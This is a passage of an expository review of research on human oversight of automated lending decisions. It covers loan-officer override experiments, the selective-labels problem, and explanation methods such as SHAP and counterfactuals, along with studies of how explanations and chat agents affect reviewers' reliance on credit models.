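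*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied lending decisions made without people. One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced automated underwriting in 2013. While it ran both systems, it randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced 140,000 loans. The machine's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than the human underwriters' loans and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

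The underwriters competed against a machine and had no automated decision to confirm or override, so the result does not show whether adding an officer to review a lender's model would help or hurt.

Human underwriters did worse than the machine on loans just below 125 percent of the car's value, the threshold above which the lender imposed stricter terms. They were bidding against other lenders for the dealers' business, and just below the threshold they could still offer a risky borrower a competitive rate. Among these loans, the machine's had a default rate eight percentage points lower after three years.

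The published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2024) found that people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. This raises a problem for the German traffic light system, which sends unclear cases to a person. Sending them to a risk analyst can still make sense if the analyst adds facts from outside the file, such as when a pension starts, instead of only rereading figures that the machine assesses better.

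### A banker's final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a large German savings bank that tested what bankers do with a model's advice and how customers respond. The customers were deciding whether to invest in other people's personal loans. Twenty-seven bankers assessed ten loans each, first on their own and then with the model's risk rating. The bankers made the final decision on whether to recommend the investment.

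The bankers' final advice matched the model's 70 percent of the time. It was three percentage points less accurate than the model's advice alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment included too few bankers to detect a moderate effect, and its results are compatible with anything from a loss in accuracy of about eight points to a gain of about two.

The researchers then gave advice to real customers at the bank's branches. Customers followed it more closely when it came from a banker working with AI than from AI alone, especially for riskier investments. They followed it just as closely when the bank presented it as the banker's own and did not mention AI. An additional online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust in a human adviser, but found no sign that they thought the advice was more accurate.

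The customers in this experiment gained by taking the advice, but an applicant could lose by trusting a flawed refusal. If a person's involvement makes a decision feel more trustworthy without making it more accurate, a refusal that mentions human review might discourage applicants from challenging it. Token review would then leave applicants worse off than no review. Yang and colleagues did not test refusals, so this is only a possibility.

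### The refusals nobody can check

A lender never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcome (the "label") exists only for the applicants the lender selected.

Repayment data can make a timid officer look better than a good one. Suppose two officers at the invented lender receive similar batches of red files, each containing 300 flawed refusals. One officer overturns only the 20 most obvious, and all 20 borrowers repay. The other overturns 200, and 10 of those borrowers default, in line with the 5 percent risk assumed earlier for such applicants. The lender earns €600 on each good loan and loses €6,000 on each bad one, so it makes €12,000 from the timid officer's decisions and €54,000 from her colleague's. But the timid officer has a perfect repayment record, while her colleague has a default rate of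 5 percent. The repayment data omit the 280 people whom the timid officer wrongly left without a loan.

The Chinese lender doesn't keep rejected applications because it understands privacy law to forbid it. Chen and colleagues argue that this has little effect on their estimate. Officers there rarely refuse a loan the model has approved, so in nearly all the missing cases the officer agreed with the model and neither added nor destroyed value. Liu accepts this for the average but wants the company to count how often officers turned down applicants the model had approved. If they did so in 20 or 30 percent of cases, the findings on soft information and fatigue would need much stronger caveats.

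The argument holds for the lender's profit, but it doesn't help an applicant. When an officer confirms the model's flawed refusal, the study's measure counts her contribution as zero, just as it would if the refusal had been correct.

Randomisation let Jansen and colleagues fairly compare the loans that people and the machine made, but it could not show how the refused applicants would have done. Costello and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their trial because they could track customers who already had some credit and see what happened when a supplier gave them more.

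None of these studies rechecked refused files or asked the applicants what was missing, so they leave open how many flawed refusals officers catch.

### Profit and fairness

Most of these studies measure decisions by what the lender earned or lost, but a decision can be good for the lender and bad for the applicant. In the American car-loan study, part of the machine's advantage came from charging borrowers more. Its interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher than those for borrowers whose applications happened to go to a person, which added about $44 a year for every $10,000 owed.

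The Chinese lender rarely loses the money it lends, partly because of how it collects debts. If a borrower does not respond, its staff may contact relatives, acquaintances or business partners to shame the borrower into paying, and the company can then sue. An officer who approves a loan that the borrower cannot afford may therefore still add to profit, even though the borrower might have been better off if the officer had followed the model's recommendation to deny it.

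Some soft information also reflects connections that an equally capable owner may lack, such as children who can help with the interest or a friend who is already a client. Taking these connections into account made the loans more profitable, but it favours people who are already well placed. Favouritism based on home-province ties, by contrast, cost the company money and put other applicants at a disadvantage, so avoiding it is both fairer and more profitable.

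Removing people can make lending fairer. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which US lenders made pandemic relief loans to businesses. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility, and traditional banks lent more to them after automating their procedures. The researchers attribute this partly to the removal of human bias. Automation also made small loans worthwhile and extended the banks' geographic reach, and a lender could have those benefits while keeping an officer for difficult cases. The lenders bore no credit risk, so the result may not hold for ordinary loans.

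### Do people override badly?

These studies can test another claim by Green, who objects to policies that rely on human oversight. Green argues that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so their overrides typically make decisions worse. Green's evidence comes mainly from laboratory experiments and American courts. Judges in several places often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledges one counterexample, a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

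In lending, the claim is too strong. The Chinese officers improved profit slightly more often than they reduced it, under the researchers' assumptions. The suppliers with the slider improved on the model in a randomised trial. The German bankers changed much of the model's advice without clearly making it worse. The car-loan study is the least favourable to human judgment, but the people in it were not overriding a model.

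The evidence better supports a narrower version of Green's argument. Officers did harm when they had a reason to favour the borrower or were rushing to keep up with colleagues, and they helped when they had information the model lacked. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a loan-evaluation experiment that varied how much of the model's reasoning evaluators could see. Selective disagreement with the model also improved decisions in that experiment, while excessive disagreement made them worse.

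Incentives may also explain why judges and loan officers err in opposite directions. Judges can expect public blame if someone they release then commits a crime, and their overrides lean towards detention. The Chinese loan officers worked under a screen that counted their approvals, and their overrides leaned towards lending.

Green's proposal that agencies should prove their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm still holds up, and the lending studies show how much that proof would require. A lender could cite the Chinese or the supplier results to argue that discretion can benefit the lender. But to show that its officers protect applicants, it would have to recheck a sample of the refusals they confirmed and count the flawed ones they missed.

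## Showing the officer why the model decided

Loan officers tend to improve on a model's decisions when they know something it has no data on. But an officer who sees only the model's decision cannot tell what data it used. She may count missed payments that the model has already counted, or leave a payslip unread because she assumes the model has already used it.

A lender can show the officer an explanation as well as the model's result. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model behaves on average across many applicants, from local explanations, which concern one person's score. The officer could learn from a global explanation that the model counts missed payments, and from a local one how much they raised this applicant's predicted risk. Bauer and colleagues say that explanations can help a human reviewer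 judge whether the reasons for a score are plausible, and so decide when to overrule it.

With rule-based systems like those at German banks in 2024, the explanation can be the rule that the applicant failed. A machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs has no such rule to display, so separate software has to produce an explanation, usually as reason codes, a feature attribution or a counterfactual.

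### Reason codes

A reason code is a short standard phrase, such as "recent missed payments" or "high existing debt", for a characteristic that hurt the applicant's score. American lenders give refused applicants such reasons, and a lender can show the same list on an officer's screen. With a points table, the software compares the applicant's points for each characteristic with the maximum, then lists the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant for a car loan gets 5 points out of 50 for payment history, 10 out of 45 for existing debt, 20 out of 40 for job stability and full marks for everything else. Her reason codes would be payment history, debt and job stability, in that order.

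The list doesn't show how many points each reason is worth, which can mislead an officer. Suppose an applicant has 90 points and needs 150, and the missed payments on her record turn out to be somebody else's. Correcting the record adds 45 points, which still leaves her short. The refusal was correct under the lender's rules even though the entry was wrong.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of the explanations that language models give for refusals, cites research by Cheon and colleagues which found that reason codes often name features that cannot alter the decision even if they change. It also cites user studies in which reason codes helped people obtain recourse as often as counterfactual explanations did, but each refusal in those studies had only one reason.

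### Dividing a score among an applicant's characteristics

A feature attribution divides a model's score among the applicant's characteristics to show how much each contributed. SHAP, a widely used technique, does this with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort.

A simple model might use only two features, income and debt. For one applicant, it predicts a 10 percent chance of default with neither feature known, 14 percent with income alone, 20 percent with debt alone and 30 percent with both. The attribution has to divide this 20-point increase between the two features. How much each feature adds depends on which one comes first, so the method averages its contribution over both orders.

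| Order in which the features enter | Points added by income | Points added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 14 − 10 = 4 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Debt, then income | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 7 | 13 |

The officer would see that income accounts for 7 points and debt for 13.

The Shapley value of a feature *i* is the average of *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) over all possible orders of the features. Here *S* is the set of features that come before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only those features are known. Twenty features have more than a million possible combinations, so the software usually samples them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

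A model normally needs a value for every feature, so when a feature is treated as unknown, the software typically substitutes other applicants' values and averages the resulting predictions. Someone has to choose those other applicants, and the choice affects the result. If the lender compares our applicant with approved borrowers whose average risk is 4 percent, the software divides 26 percentage points among the features instead of 20.

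The two numbers also don't show how the features interact. Income alone adds 4 points and debt alone adds 10, for a total of 14. The other 6 points arise only because low income and high debt occur together, and the method splits them equally between the two features. An officer who finds that the recorded income is wrong might subtract its 7 points and expect a risk of 23 percent. But the model predicted 20 percent with income unknown, and its prediction with the correct income could be different from both. She has to enter the correct figure and run the model again to get that prediction.

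More importantly, the attribution describes the model and does not show whether the model is right about this applicant. Debt would still account for 13 points if it belonged to another person with the same name. Severance pay would not appear if the model had no field for it. Two applicants with identical data get identical attributions, even if one later repays and the other defaults.

### The nearest approval

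A counterfactual explanation states what change in the applicant's data would have led to a different decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. To find such a change, an algorithm searches for the version of the application that is most similar to the original but gets a different decision.

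Similarity can be defined in different ways, and someone has to choose one. Suppose a simple model predicts the risk of default, in percent, as 16 − 4 × monthly income + 0.5 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant who earns €2,500 a month and owes €10,000 has a predicted risk of 11 percent, and the lender's cut-off is 9 percent. She would qualify if she earned €3,000 a month or if she owed €6,000.

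The algorithm can compare a €500 change in income with a €4,000 change in debt by dividing each by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by €1,000 and debts by €5,000, the income change is smaller (0.5 against 0.8), so the officer sees a counterfactual about income. If debts typically vary by €10,000 instead, the debt change is smaller (0.4 against 0.5), so she sees one about debt, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

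A counterfactual can still help an officer, because it shows how large an error would have to be to matter. On seeing that €3,000 a month would have been enough, she can check the payslip for that amount. But suppose the real mistake is a €5,000 loan that the credit bureau recorded twice. With the correct debt, the predicted risk is 8.5 percent and the refusal was flawed, yet the counterfactual has sent her to the payslip, where everything is in order. Huang and Grote likewise conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. (Whether they help an applicant challenge a refusal is a separate matter.)

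### When explanations disagree

Two models can refuse the same applicant with the same predicted risk and still produce different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models built from decision trees with linear models, which add up a weighted contribution from each feature. Even when their predictions were identical, their attributions differed systematically on every dataset, both with SHAP and with LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around one applicant with a linear formula.

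If a lender replaced its model with an equally accurate one of another type, the main reason shown to the officer for the same applicant might change from debt to income. Both attributions may be faithful, since the two models may use the data differently. The officer is mistaken only if she takes an attribution as a finding about the applicant, for example that debt makes this person risky.

Attributions may also misrepresent the model. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on artificial and real datasets and found that no method was best in all conditions. It warns that a lender that picks a method by reputation may get explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate". In *Explainable AI needs formal notions*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that popular explanation methods cannot reliably answer important questions about a model or a particular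 input, and are unfit for quality control.

The lender's motives also matter. In a talk described in the blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished adversarial settings from cooperative ones, where the people giving and using an explanation both want it to be accurate. A lender explaining its model to its own officers is closer to the cooperative case than a lender explaining a refusal to the applicant. That advantage disappears if the lender mainly wants its officers to confirm refusals quickly.

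### Why an explanation cannot show that a refusal was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that better software would not remove the main limitation, because even an accurate explanation combined with common sense does not give sufficient grounds for reversing a decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. The applicant might have repaid, or her true probability of default, given her correct data, might be below the lender's cut-off. Nobody can observe either when the lender decides. The hope is that an explanation will expose the mistake by conflicting with something a sensible person knows about lending. They go through several such conflicts and assume each time that the sensible person is right.

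Suppose the lender refused an applicant who earns €2,500 a month, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved her at €2,510. An officer may feel that two people so alike should get the same answer. If they should, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval at €2,510. Any cut-off produces such pairs, and some cut-offs are justified. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old, because only the second can legally take out the loan.

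Another clash involves LIME, which generates slightly altered versions of the applicant's file, collects the model's prediction for each and fits its linear formula to the results. Suppose the formula shows that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, which the officer rightly finds absurd. If the formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's predictions for similar applicants must be wrong. But the error may be too small to change the decision. If the model puts an applicant's risk at 30 percent and the true risk is 27 percent, a lender with a cut-off of 9 percent should still refuse her.

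Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, which looks for a few characteristics that are enough to determine the model's decision for nearly all similar applicants. They consider the one variant of Shapley values they discuss even weaker, because it relies on predictions for people very unlike the applicant. In each case, an officer can infer at most that the model makes an error somewhere near this applicant. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is a weak reason to reverse a particular refusal.

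The paper is about applicants who want to challenge a decision, but its argument applies equally to an officer reading the same explanation. The argument is about proof, however, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a clash with common sense can be a starting point for a challenge. An officer can investigate the clash by opening the file, which an applicant usually cannot do.

They describe three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

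- **Wrong data.** If the recorded income is wrong and the model approves the applicant once someone corrects it, the lender should reverse the refusal by its own standards.
- **A relevant fact the model did not consider.** The severance pay in the German case is an example. The lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so somebody has to judge how much it changes the risk.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** A developer makes some arbitrary choices when training a model, and other choices would have produced models that fit the data just as well. Suppose 100 such models assess an applicant, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 of the models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random from the group therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong.

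The first two match the two sources of flawed refusals at the hypothetical lender. The third concerns the model itself, and an officer could not discover it by reading a file. The lender would have to train the extra models and show her their decisions. This would cost more than producing an attribution from the model it already has.

### Two experiments with microloans

Two field experiments in microlending, both involving the researchers Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang, suggest that explanations can be useful to officers even though they prove so little.

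Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian microloan company, which W. P. Carey News' *Better together* (2025) places in China. They varied how much information loan officers had, whether the officers worked with the model and whether they saw an explanation of its recommendation. Some officers had 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income and repayment history. Others had about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online games and how often the applicant visited malls or hospitals. W. P. Carey News reports these default rates:

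| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | Its usual data | 12.8% |
| Officers without the model | About 70 facts | 10.6% |
| The model alone | About 70 facts | 5.2% |
| Officers with the model and its explanations | About 70 facts | 3.1% |

The last two rows matter most for human review. Officers who had both the extra information and the explanations cut the default rate by 2.1 percentage points, or about two fifths, compared with the model alone. Neither the information nor the explanations alone were enough to beat the model. Explanations helped officers who had only the 12 facts, lowering their default rate by 2.5 points compared with officers who had the same facts and no AI, but did not make them better than the model.

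W. P. Carey News does not give the number of loans behind these rates. With fewer than about 700 loans in each group, a gap of 2.1 points could plausibly be due to chance, although Lu and Zhang describe the reduction as significant. A lower default rate can also mean that officers refused more people. Lu and Zhang's finding that predictions became more accurate is some evidence against that.

Lu and Zhang think that seeing unfamiliar facts, along with an explanation of how the model had used them, made officers rethink the case and connect these facts with overlooked ones that could correct the model's mistakes. For example, the model favoured men because it gave a lot of weight to online gaming, which men do more. Officers who saw the explanations partly corrected this bias.

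They also found that officers contributed most when the applicant's characteristics did not form a consistent pattern. Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine, the opposite of what the German traffic light does.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the loan-evaluation experiment in which disagreement helped when it was selective but did harm when it was excessive. The experiment had four conditions, in which people had either limited or rich information and either saw the model's rationale or didn't. Overall, people and the model together made better decisions than either did alone, though the benefit varied in size across conditions.

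Showing evaluators the model's rationale changed which recommendations they overrode but did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with the model, Lu told ASU News. They wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers, without a significant rise in approvals that ended in default. This kind of improvement matters most to applicants, but Lu did not say how large it was or how many evaluators and applications were involved. The finding also depends on how the researchers determined which rejected borrowers would have repaid, which lenders normally never learn.

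The two studies have similar designs and two researchers in common, so they are not independent confirmations. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, people improved on the model only when they had both rich information and explanations, while *The Power of Disagreement* reports a more general benefit from collaboration. Both involved small loans, and at least the first used personal data far beyond the income, debts and account history that German lenders described, so a mortgage lender cannot assume it would see the same gains.

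### How an odd explanation can help

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang and colleagues found that "algorithm self-contradiction" prompted the useful overrides. This meant that the factors the model highlighted seemed inconsistent with one another or with the case. Such contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree with the model and helped them do so at the right time. Differences between how evaluators and the model assessed applications also led to disagreement, but did not improve decisions.

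This is compatible with the argument that explanations cannot show that a refusal is wrong. An inconsistency gives the officer a reason to look further, and what she then finds can justify the override. Liu similarly saw small-business loan officers use striking figures, such as a large jump in cash flow, as "red flags" for where to ask for more information.

In the German severance case, an attribution might have shown that a recorded income of zero was the main reason for the refusal, while a long history of regular salary payments lowered the applicant's estimated risk. A sudden loss of income after decades of salary is a good reason to call the applicant. The attribution would not have revealed his severance pay or pension, but the officer could have learned about both by asking.

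The explanation can also look odd when the model's decision is correct. An officer may be surprised that a very high income raised an applicant's estimated risk. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that exceptionally high incomes can go with irregular self-employment, so the model may be right. If she overrides it only because the explanation surprised her, she may replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

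At the invented lender, 300 of the 3,000 red files are flawed refusals. If the explanation looks odd in 60 percent of the flawed files and 10 percent of the sound ones, officers would find odd explanations in 180 flawed refusals and 270 sound ones. An odd explanation therefore raises the chance that a refusal is flawed from 10 percent to 40 percent. Those files are well worth checking, but an officer who overturned all 450 would be wrong more often than right.

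The lender's two officers could manage this workload, which would take 275 of their 294 available hours. Reading 3,000 explanations at a minute each would take 50 hours, and spending half an hour on each of the 450 files with odd-looking explanations would take another 225. They would still miss the 120 flawed refusals with ordinary-looking explanations, including many where nothing in the data showed that a fact was missing.

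### When the model is nearly always right

The model in *The Power of Disagreement* was already highly accurate, and Lu attributes the gains to a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. The more accurate the model, the fewer decisions an officer can override and still improve on it. If a model is wrong in 5 files out of 100 and an officer overrides 10, she corrects at most 5 errors and introduces at least 5 new ones, so she cannot end up more accurate than the model.

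Odd explanations also become a weaker signal when fewer refusals are flawed. If only one in a hundred of the invented lender's red files were flawed, and explanations looked odd as often as before, officers would find 18 flawed refusals among 315 odd files, or about 6 percent. They would also read nearly 2,700 ordinary explanations a month, almost all for sound refusals, and agreeing could easily become a habit. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues that found readers rely too much on explanations even when the explanations are wrong, so a convincing list of reasons may reinforce automation bias.

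Even a very accurate model can make the wrong decision if someone enters an applicant's income incorrectly. An officer using such a model has less reason to question how it weighs income against debt than to check that both figures are correct. Explanations that look odd can help her choose which payslips to check or which applicants to call, and she can override the model only if she finds a wrong entry or a missing fact.

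## Letting the officer question the model and the applicant

After reading an explanation on a screen, the officer may still wonder whether the model would refuse if the applicant earned a little more, or why it gave so much weight to debt. A lender can let her ask the software such questions through a chat window or a screen that offers several kinds of explanation. She has to ask the applicant about other things, such as why their income suddenly stopped.

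An officer who questions the model can learn how it arrived at a score, but every answer comes from data and rules the lender already has. The applicant can supply a fact that nobody recorded or show that a recorded one is wrong. Giving officers a chatbot makes the model easier to question but doesn't help them hear from applicants.

### A loan experiment with five versions of the software

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) is the fullest test of letting people question a model about its advice (XAI means explainable AI). The researchers recruited 306 people online, and each judged ten loan applicants from a public dataset. Participants saw eleven facts about each applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and decided on their own whether the person was creditworthy. They then saw the model's advice, which was right 70 percent of the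 time, and could change their answer.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of about 60:

- **Advice only.** Participants saw the model's recommendation without any explanation.
- **Dashboard.** They could also open five tools: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, a chart of how one feature affects predictions in general, the steps that led to the recommendation, and a what-if tool that reran the model on altered data.
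- **Scripted chat.** They reached the same five tools by choosing from prepared questions.
- **Scripted chat with feedback.** The chat also compared the three facts that had mattered most to the participant with the model's explanations.
- **Language-model agent.** They typed questions freely, and an agent built on GPT-4 ran the tools and put the results into words.

He and colleagues focused on cases in which a participant's first judgment differed from the model's advice. There were only two possible answers, so one of them had to be right. "Relative positive AI reliance" is the share of cases with correct advice in which the participant switched to it. "Relative positive self-reliance" is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the participant kept her own correct judgment. Someone who always switched to the model's advice would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

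| Version | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct judgment against wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average time in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat with feedback | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 45 minutes |
| Language-model agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 62 minutes |

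All four groups that saw explanations gave up correct judgments significantly more often than the group that saw only advice, and people who used the agent did so more often than people who used the dashboard. Only the scripted chat clearly helped people accept correct advice. The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance.

Accuracy changed little because the losses from accepting bad advice largely offset the gains from accepting good advice. A participant who always followed the model would have been right in 70 percent of cases, more often than any group was. But a lender that pays for human review wants officers to catch the model's errors. Suppose the officers at the invented lender initially recognise 100 of the 300 flawed refusals. If they behaved like these participants, they would stand by their judgment in 57 of those cases after seeing the recommendation alone, and in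 only 11 after discussing it with the agent.

### An illusion of understanding

He and colleagues think the likely cause is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something much better than they do. A participant who has looked at several charts and received fluent answers may feel that she knows how the model works, and so trust it even when it is wrong. Participants with the dashboard or either scripted chat rated the system as more understandable and predictable than those with advice only. Across the experiment, participants who felt they understood the system better also tended to rely on it too much.

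The agent's users also scored worst on the study's objective measure of understanding, which compared the facts participants called most important with the model's ranking. That measure is imperfect, since a person can understand the model and still weigh the facts differently. People who were generally inclined to trust automation both reported more understanding and followed the advice more, so that inclination may also explain part of the correlation between the two.

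Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked more closely at how the illusion arises. They showed nine people without machine-learning training three explanations of one applicant's score for a higher credit card limit, then asked questions that no single explanation could fully answer. Participants invented a rule for reading the chart and answered from that, rarely saying that the information was missing. For example, seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation were those that had mattered most to the score. A loan officer who made this mistake might check the applicant's income for errors because the counterfactual mentioned it, and never check the debts, even if they had affected the score more.

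Neither a dashboard showing all three explanations nor a chat that answered each question with a suitable chart reliably corrected these mistakes. Some participants treated a second chart as confirmation of what they had wrongly read into the first. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chat that first tells users why the current explanation cannot answer their question, then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, it made people significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support. The study measured how well people understood explanations, not whether they would make better lending decisions.

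He and colleagues' figures may not apply directly to a bank. Their participants were mostly laypeople, who had only eleven facts and no documents to check. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model's answers might be more open about uncertainty, or just more persuasive. The comparison with the agent was also a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, so the most striking result is more exploratory than the others.

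### Why explanations help in some tasks

Other experiments have found that explanations do not always make people too trusting. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from a model that was right 60 percent of the time. With the answer alone, participants were right 48.5 percent of the time. With an explanation written by a language model, they were right 72.5 percent of the time, well above the model's own accuracy. They also recovered from wrong advice more often than participants with any other kind of help, though less than half the time.

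*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance either. Participants often used the evidence they were given to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

The difference is probably because people in these tasks could check what they read. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, and a fact-checker can compare a claim with the evidence. A loan officer cannot tell from a file whether a debt should add 13 points to an applicant's risk, but she can check whether the debt belongs to the applicant. If this explanation is right, a chat tool should help her more by opening the credit record than by explaining the model's reasoning at greater length.

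### Professionals who trusted the model too little

The closest evidence on professionals comes from *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), a study of 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice round, each made 50 decisions about real past applications to the lender Home Credit and earned ten cents for every correct one. They made ten decisions without AI and ten with the model's estimate of the percentage chance that the applicant would repay on time. For the other thirty, they learned only whether the estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 percent.

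These professionals relied on the model too little. They were right in about 68 percent of cases without AI and 70 percent with the exact estimate, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had followed the model every time, they would have been right in 82 percent. The yes-or-no signal at 50 percent raised their accuracy to 74 percent, while the thresholds of 30 and 70 percent worked no better than having no AI.

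An officer who has her own doubts about an applicant may refuse when she sees an estimate of 55 percent. If she knows only that the estimate is above 50 percent, it could be 95, so she is more likely to approve. This may explain why people decided better with less information. Most of the improvement came from professionals approving creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused.

This does not contradict the findings on laypeople, because Dreyfuss and Hoong offered neither explanations nor a chat. We still don't know whether twelve years in lending would protect someone against a persuasive agent. Dreyfuss and Hoong's participants also had no information about the applicants that the model lacked, so the best they could do was agree with it. But an officer who has just learned about a pension missing from the model's data could make worse decisions if a display makes her follow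 the model more closely. In 2025 Dreyfuss and Hoong were running further experiments in which people had private information, such as an interview unavailable to the AI.

### Fitting the display to the officer

The professionals differed a good deal in how they used the AI. Compared with working without AI, the signal at 50 percent raised men's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and women's by 2.6, from about the same starting level. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore estimated how each person weighed the model's advice against their own judgment, and simulated which threshold would suit each person best. About 45 percent of participants would have received a threshold other than 50, and average accuracy would have risen by another 2.5 points.

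That gain is only a prediction. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a trial to test it (American Economic Association registry, number 15758). They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan professionals and use a first round of decisions to learn each person's habits. In a second round, half would get a personal threshold, a quarter the standard one, and a quarter a signal that had performed well on average in the first round. The trial was due to end on 14 June 2025, but its registry entry, last updated two weeks earlier, lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

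Personal thresholds may also go out of date. An exploratory analysis in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people develop different strategies for using AI depending on the assistance they saw earlier. A lender that adjusts the display to an officer's habits may change those habits, and would have to keep measuring them.

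### Designs that provoke doubt

Several designs try to make a reviewer think before she agrees with a model. The simplest has her record her own judgment before she sees the model's advice. All of He and colleagues' participants did this, and those with explanations still gave up most of the correct judgments that the model contradicted. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the timing. In a random tenth of cases, participants gave no estimate before seeing the second piece of information, and in a random tenth they saw the AI's signal before the application. Neither change systematically affected their decisions.

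Another proposal is for the software to present evidence for and against the reviewer's own view instead of defending a recommendation. He and colleagues designed the scripted chat with feedback along these lines, but its users kept about as few of their correct judgments as users of the ordinary scripted chat did. The design was a mild version of the proposal, since it compared the participant's reasons with the model's but did not build full cases for approving and for refusing.

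Stronger interventions have worked outside lending. In work cited by He and colleagues, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reduced over-reliance by making people engage more thoughtfully with the explanations they saw, and Chiang and Yin reduced it with a short tutorial on the AI system's limitations.

A lender can also require officers to write down their reasons. The Chinese small-business lender does this for every decision, but Chen and colleagues had no comparison group of officers without the requirement, so their study does not show whether writing reasons improves decisions. Tian Lu, who ran the loan experiments on selective disagreement, told ASU News that lenders should highlight signals that help staff spot a mismatch between the model and the case, and set rules for when staff may override the model. Lu's experiments did not test such rules.

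All of these designs assume that the officer wants to know why the model decided as it did. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that participants preferred not to learn about discrimination that earned them money. If a lender makes questioning optional, its officers may skip it when the answer could reveal discrimination.

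### What an officer may now be handed

Newer tools are "agentic", meaning the software chooses which programs to run in response to a request. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype for credit assessment. If an officer asks why an applicant looks risky, the system sends the question to the model and its explanation tool. It searches the lender's policy document for questions about lending rules and queries a database for questions about past loans.

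For each applicant, the system gives the officer a package containing an estimated probability of default, a risk level, the features that raised and lowered the estimate, relevant policy passages, figures from the loan records and a written summary. The package keeps these sources separate so that the officer does not mistake generated text for the model's output or the lender's policy.

Tiwari tested the parts separately. The policy search put the right section first for 26 of 28 questions, and the system sent 43 of 45 requests to the right place. The model that predicts defaults was much less reliable. On 56,311 American loans from 2018, it flagged 22,091 as likely defaults, but about three quarters of those borrowers had repaid in full. It also missed 3,118 of the 8,867 loans that did default. An officer would receive equally well-organized output whether the model was right or wrong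 about the applicant.

The test of the complete package used a single applicant and checked that all the parts were present and correctly connected. None of the paper's seven research questions is about whether people make better decisions with the package. A lender should want to know that first, because He and colleagues found that a feeling of understanding made participants defer to the AI, and a well-organised package could easily strengthen that feeling.

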